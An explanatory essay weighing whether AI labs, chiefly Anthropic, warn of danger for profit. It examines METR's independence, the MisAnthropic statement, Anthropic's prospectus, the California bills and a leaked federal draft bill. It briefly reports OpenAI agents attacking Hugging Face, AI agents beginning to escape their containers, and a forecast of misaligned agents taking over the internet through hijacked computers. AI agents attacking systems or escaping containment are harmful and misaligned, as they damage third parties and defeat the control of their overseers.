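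Gyges's best objections would hold even if no one owned shares in a lab. METR takes free *tokens*, the units in which labs sell the use of their models, and these could be worth millions of dollars. METR discloses that some of its staff have close friends at the labs. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and Anthropic can end its access at any time. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own the company's equity or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's reliance on that access is hard to reconcile with the requirement of operational independence.

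### What METR published

Bass's theory makes two opposing predictions. If METR needs Anthropic's shares to rise, it should go easy on the company. If it profits from what he calls "AI Doom", it should exaggerate the danger. Together these predictions cover nearly anything METR could say, since a reassuring report protects the shares and an alarming one spreads fear. No report can then count as evidence for the theory, because none could have counted against it. The two alleged motives therefore have to be judged separately.

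METR has publicly criticized Anthropic. In May 2026 it reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI speeding up AI research, and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing.

Two more publications came out on November 5, about two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, when bad news would have been most awkward. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also criticized Anthropic's wording. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic had told the public that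 AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its report, the company put its central estimate just under 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

The second publication estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That finding is a poor test of bias, because it could both frighten the public and please investors.

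The evidence also counts against the other half of the theory, that METR inflates the danger. METR agreed that the risk was low. In March, it had found the evidence generally clear in another Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by its model. METR also ran a randomized trial in which experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them, a result that someone promoting AI's power would be unlikely to publicize.

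This record counts against the crude version of the charge. METR could still be under pressure, since an evaluator could publish tolerable criticisms and withhold worse ones. Elizabeth Barnes, who leads METR, has written that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

Readers also can't check everything that METR did publish. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for the November assessment, that its staff did the equivalent of two and a half people's full-time work over eleven weeks, and that they held about fifteen interviews. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, defended the redactions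 in a letter to a parliamentary committee on December 4, saying the information could help other developers go faster. She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

METR's ties to the labs matter most for the redacted parts, because the public has to trust METR about what they contain. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards cannot rest on judgments that outsiders can't inspect. Publishing more of the evidence would help a doubtful reader more than finding an evaluator whose donors have fewer conflicts of interest.

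### Money and silence

Funding may also lead people to say nothing, which leaves no statement to examine. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, a coalition declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which was organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The coalition accused the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning about the danger, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the center also accused Anthropic of dropping its unilateral commitments to pause and of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

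Dan Hendrycks, the center's executive director, has claimed that other safety groups backed the statement in private but feared for their funding. If he is right, money shaped the debate without anyone giving an order or changing their conclusions. This could happen even if no donor wanted it, as long as a group expected a donor with Anthropic shares to take offense.

But Hendrycks is describing private conversations, and he has an interest in making his coalition look larger than its list of names. Some groups may have stayed away because they disliked the wording, or because they think Anthropic is better than its rivals. The fear also didn't stop everyone, since the signatories include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute. A fairer test would check whether groups that depend on Anthropic investors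 signed less often than similar groups that don't.

His claim is still a reason not to infer much from the missing names. In the invented example, silence from the tester who loses by warning lowered the chance of danger only to 11%. If a safety group would lose a lot by criticizing Anthropic, its failure to sign is weak evidence of what its staff believe.

The signatures differ in value for the same reason. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a rival of Anthropic, and now runs another AI company, so he may gain if Anthropic is embarrassed. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming one of its evaluators, so he may have had something to lose by signing. But anyone can examine the documents and bills behind the charges about weakened pledges and lobbying, so it hardly matters who signed when judging those charges.

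### The same charge against the critics

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) applied "follow the money" to the people who use it against AI safety. He studied the reaction on X after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, resigned on September 8 in a thread that drew 173 million views and set off weeks of news coverage about AI risk. With the help of AI tools, Johnston ran keyword searches, collected more than 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts that were attacking AI-safety advocates. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including claims that the movement is a "doomer cult", claims that it belongs to the "woke left", and criticism of METR.

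All nine had been around for a long time, and each spiked just after the resignation. Johnston attributes much of the activity to an overlapping network of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups, among them Leading the Future and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. He also found that people with no known industry ties posted heavily, including some on the left who dismiss safety fears as industry hype.

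His data show who was vocal, but not whether anyone paid for the posts or coordinated them. A thread with 173 million views would prompt opponents of regulation to start posting at the same time even without a plan, and supporters of regulation presumably posted more that week too. He picked accounts that were already pushing the attacks, so the sample can't show how common such views were among other users. An investor in AI may oppose regulation because he owns the shares, or he may have bought the shares because he was already optimistic about the technology.

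Johnston has an interest of his own. He founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that presses AI companies to keep their safety promises, and he and its donors would gain if the public saw the backlash as an industry operation. He concedes that safety groups are well funded too and that any powerful interest group deserves skepticism, but he claims the accusation applies equally to the people making it.

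Showing that a speaker has an interest is not enough to settle an argument. A rule that disqualified everyone with an interest would remove Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future, Anthropic, METR, Hendrycks and Johnston from the debate. It would leave only people with nothing at stake, few of whom have tested an advanced model or been inside a lab. It would also discard METR's criticism of the size of Anthropic's survey sample, which is right or wrong regardless of who funds METR.

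## Testing the charge that AI labs warn of danger for profit

Jacob Coxon expected people to suspect a profit motive. In the thread announcing his resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

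Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace of AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each lab, common safety standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. OpenAI called for independent auditors if the government would not regulate, and said it had paused training of its most advanced models. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), the Associated Press asked what the companies had to gain.

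Critics have given three different answers, which people often run together:

- The *hype charge* is that warnings about AI's dangers are advertising for AI's power. A product that could kill everyone can surely handle your paperwork.
- The distraction charge is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms happening now. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that "once again we're talking about existential risk" while other dangers get less attention, such as military AI that already helps to kill people. She is now a fellow at a security research lab, and her field would presumably gain from that attention.
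- The capture charge is that labs want rules that protect them from competition. David Sacks, himself a venture capitalist, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Two AI researchers had made similar accusations against the big labs in 2023: Andrew Ng, who runs a fund that starts AI companies, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which was giving its models away.

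A sincere lab would also warn of danger and ask for rules, so the warnings alone are not enough to tell whether any of these charges is right. The useful evidence is conduct that would be expected of a lab seeking profit but not of one that believes its own warnings.

### Do the warnings sell anything?

If the warnings are advertising, they should get louder when a lab needs money, and they should flatter the product.

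The timing of Amodei's essay fits both the charge and his own explanation, so it is little help in deciding between them. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus, and Amodei published his essay in mid-September, about six weeks before the full prospectus became public. He says he changed his mind over the summer because AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

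The content fits the charge less well. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. An advertiser might tolerate that admission, because an agent that can break into computers is capable. It is harder to see how a senior scientist's admission that Anthropic has no plan would help the company sell anything.

The prospectus is a better test, because investors are supposed to be the audience for the hype. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic telling investors that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But the company opens the document with cures for diseases and economic growth. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks the danger is real and Anthropic's response inadequate, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company mentions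 existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down "quite a lot" to sound like a normal business.

Where danger does appear, Anthropic presents it as a cost. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports a warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Lawyers put every conceivable risk into a prospectus because investors can sue over the ones a company leaves out, so the length of the risk section, about 94 pages out of 300, means little.

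Anthropic's prospectus, the document used to sell its shares, discusses extinction in milder terms than its chief executive's essay does. The hype charge predicts the opposite. The company may have saved its dramatic claims for the press and kept the prospectus sober for legal reasons, but anyone who defends the charge this way gives up its most checkable prediction.

### Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander gives the fullest answer to the critics in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He has a side in the dispute, since he helped write *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI may wipe out humanity. He argues that experts with no ties to the labs are just as worried, that the labs' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

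As evidence of expert opinion, he cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, most of them academics without a company affiliation. By his account, over half put the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 10% or more, and 72% wanted AI safety research given higher priority. People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer such a survey, and someone who gives an outcome a 10% chance doesn't expect it to happen. Still, a marketing plan at Anthropic can't explain why academics who own none of its shares give answers like these.

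Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for their work on deep learning. He says neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until 2023, as Alexander mentions in the same paragraph. The error barely weakens his argument, because Hinton left Google to warn people full-time. Alexander then notes that LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. LeCun's reasons for not worrying deserve the same treatment as Amodei's reasons for worrying, and the value of his company doesn't show that they are wrong.

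Among the leaders, the evidence is strongest for Amodei. Alexander links to a 62-page record of an October 2013 debate in which Amodei, who did not then work in the technology industry, discussed the risk from superintelligent AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped they could cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed to OpenAI's executives that labs form a coalition that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalls that OpenAI's Greg Brockman kept returning to how the company could raise money and win.

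Amodei's 2026 plan has much in common with Hedley's proposal, which came nine years before the share sale, so he can't have invented the idea to support the sale. The capture charge is about whether his interests have since shaped which remedies he prefers, and the old documents don't settle that.

Alexander's point about foolish plots is weaker, because companies do sometimes carry out foolish plans. But this plan would need an unusually cooperative government. President Trump has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China, which suggests he is not preparing to license a few trusted labs.

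### People who gave up money to speak

Some of the people warning of danger had a financial reason to keep quiet. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, although Alexander says the refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

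Accounts differ on how long Coxon worked at Anthropic. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) puts it at three years. Mills, drawing on an interview with him, reports that he was there for only four months and that employees must stay six months before their shares vest. If he had been there for three years, he would have left with vested shares, and leaving would have cost him much less.

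He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he wants a pause in development, which is unlikely to raise their price. This weakens the charge a cynic could make that he is advertising for the whole industry.

A warning that costs the speaker money is much better evidence than one that earns the speaker money, as the earlier example of the three testers showed. But Coxon's sacrifice is evidence only of his own beliefs. His former colleagues kept their shares, so their motives have to be judged on other grounds. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, so his resignation doesn't support every accusation people have since based on it.

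### Do the warnings hide present harms?

A lab using extinction as a distraction would avoid discussing current harms, or at least avoid fights over them. Anthropic has avoided neither. Amodei's essay is based largely on a real incident from July, and he lists cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption among the risks. In its prospectus, the company discusses surveillance by authoritarian governments and the concentration of wealth and power.

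Anthropic has also had a long and expensive fight over military AI, Shoker's subject. It refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War then labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that one court largely sided with Anthropic in August and that an appeals panel upheld the label in September. The company warns investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases. A company that wanted the public to forget about military AI would be unlikely to have chosen this dispute.

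A milder form of the charge is closer to what Shoker said. Newspapers have limited space, so weeks of stories about extinction may crowd out stories about data centers or drones, whether or not anyone planned it. Evidence about Anthropic's motives couldn't refute this claim. To settle it, someone would have to count the coverage before and after Coxon's thread. The result could go either way, because the thread also drew attention to the summer's hacking incidents.

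Matthew Butterick (2026), a lawyer and programmer, makes a related objection to the extinction scenarios in *Big AI to humanity*, calling them mainly "a vessel for fear" that does nothing to point towards realistic policy. He discloses that he is co-counsel in eight copyright suits over AI, so he has an interest in keeping attention on what AI companies have already done. He also concedes that AI agents could plausibly break out of their containers, because this has begun to happen.

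### What the labs asked for in California

The charge of regulatory capture is about rules, so the best evidence is the text of the rules that labs have supported and opposed. A lab seeking capture should favor laws that burden its rivals more than itself, while a lab that believes its own warnings should sometimes accept a law that hurts it.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required safety plans from developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed it and said such rules belonged at the federal level. In July, Anthropic said it would not support the bill without amendments, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes, and in August Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed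 its costs, though the company was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill.

*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) mentions Anthropic's public opposition to SB 1047 but not the August letter. Anthropic helped to weaken the bill and then gave lukewarm support to the weaker version.

In 2025 California passed SB 53, which mostly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it, but OpenAI did not and urged Newsom to count companies as compliant if they already followed federal or European rules. Lansing calls SB 53 "far weaker" than its predecessor. It also required little change from Anthropic, which already published much of what the law requires. Amodei has since said that the company argued for a stronger version, but this rests on his word, since few outsiders saw the negotiations.

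These positions fit poorly with Sacks's version of the charge, that labs use fear to crush startups. SB 1047's cost threshold and SB 53's heaviest duties were both aimed at the biggest developers, and a startup training small models would have fallen below the threshold and been exempt from those duties. Ng and LeCun had a better case, because they were worried about the effect on models that anyone can download, and a company like Meta could face liability for what strangers did with a large model it had released. OpenAI's record looks like an ordinary company's dislike of regulation, and Brockman's gifts to Leading the Future fit that impression.

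### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the bill's main threshold would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The table sorts the other provisions, described in Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), by their likely effect on Anthropic.

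| Provision | Effect on Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators must assess models and practices for catastrophic risk | A cost, though perhaps a small one, because evaluators could certify themselves |
| Rules on security, on models escaping containment and on AI that automates AI research | A cost |
| The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court before it can block a model | A benefit |
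| The court must weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, users and the public | A benefit |
| Federal law overrides state laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, but not child-safety laws | A benefit |
| State legislatures and courts may not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk | A benefit |

Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model on the market. He thought the draft would probably make it harder to block a model than it is under existing law. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim adds that Commerce could never set standards of its own, so any stronger rule would need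 another act of Congress.

The draft bill is the most damaging evidence about Anthropic's motives, but it supports a different accusation from the one Sacks made. Easy audits and a high threshold for blocking models would help small developers too, so the bill would do little to keep rivals out. It would benefit Anthropic by protecting it from stricter regulation, including by states that had already acted. These provisions fit the definition of regulatory capture, which includes rules that serve the firms they are supposed to restrain. But a company that exaggerated danger to bring on heavy regulation would have written a tougher bill.

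Anthropic defends the draft as a starting point. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, as saying that the draft did not contain everything the company would like to see in law. According to Hashim, Cimino also said that the language overriding state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Mowshowitz was not persuaded, arguing that people who circulate a bill are normally showing what they would settle for.

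Amodei publicly answered Calvin with a list of decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the list included strict biological safeguards, the delayed release of its Mythos model, the clash with the Pentagon and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these were expensive, but he thinks that in several cases other considerations compelled the company to act as it did. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill better.

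### Who gains from a slowdown

Amodei's larger proposal, a coordinated slowdown, raises a harder problem because companies that agree to limit their output are normally called a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) responds, "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". People who want regulation have similar doubts. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

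Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to suppose that Amodei means what he says, but still objects that he is proposing a slowdown while his own company is ahead. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He also says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Anthropic was then well behind OpenAI. His argument is reasonable, but a company protecting its own position would also have begun to favor a slowdown at about the time it took the lead.

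His rivals' reaction counts somewhat against the suspicion. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favorably, although a freeze would have left them behind Anthropic. But all three would gain if the freeze also held back everyone behind them.

In prospectus passages that Lansing quotes, Anthropic told investors that the rules it advocates "would apply to us" and could delay new models or slow its growth relative to competitors. It also warned that its positions on AI safety could provoke political backlash. Statements in a prospectus about what could happen are weak evidence. The prospectus also says that regulators have used Anthropic's disclosures as grounds for scrutinizing it more closely than less open competitors, which is more informative because it is a claim about something that has already happened.

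The filing also limits what Anthropic is offering. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company will bring in the outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. The company also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to help build better AI, a process Amodei says companies should pursue "very carefully, if at all". Both an honest company caught in a race and a member of a cartel would want a rule that binds everyone.

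### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle described this kind of overlap in 1983. Some places in the American South banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong, and bootleggers benefited because legal shops were closed that day. Without the two groups needing to conspire, the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the bans, and the bootleggers had money to help get them passed.

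Yandle's point weakens Alexander's reply as a defense against the capture charge. Alexander shows that Hinton, Bengio, the surveyed academics and probably Amodei are sincere Baptists. But a sincere Baptist can support a law that enriches a bootlegger, and at an AI lab the same person can be both. An Anthropic employee may worry about extinction and also own shares that would rise if the rules suited Anthropic.

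Baptists and bootleggers differ over the details of the law. A Baptist wants the ban enforced against everybody, including the bootlegger, who would prefer lax enforcement. In Anthropic's draft, safety campaigners objected to the self-certified evaluators, the difficult court test and the override of state law. The company's interest is most likely to conflict with public safety on these points, and the campaigners could identify them by reading the bill, without knowing Amodei's state of mind.

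His next proposal will need to be read the same way. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, sets out five principles for legislation, including audits, evaluators inside the labs and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Whether that is stricter than the October draft depends on who would appoint the auditors and what would happen to a lab that broke the speed limit.

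Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands. If so, that is an objection to policies based on that fear, even if everyone who supports them is sincere.

Evidence about motive doesn't settle whether the warnings are true. In September Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He may believe this and still be wrong about what the agents can do or how well people can defend against them. A memo showing that he wrote it to lift the share price wouldn't change what the agents can do, and researchers would still have to test them to find out.
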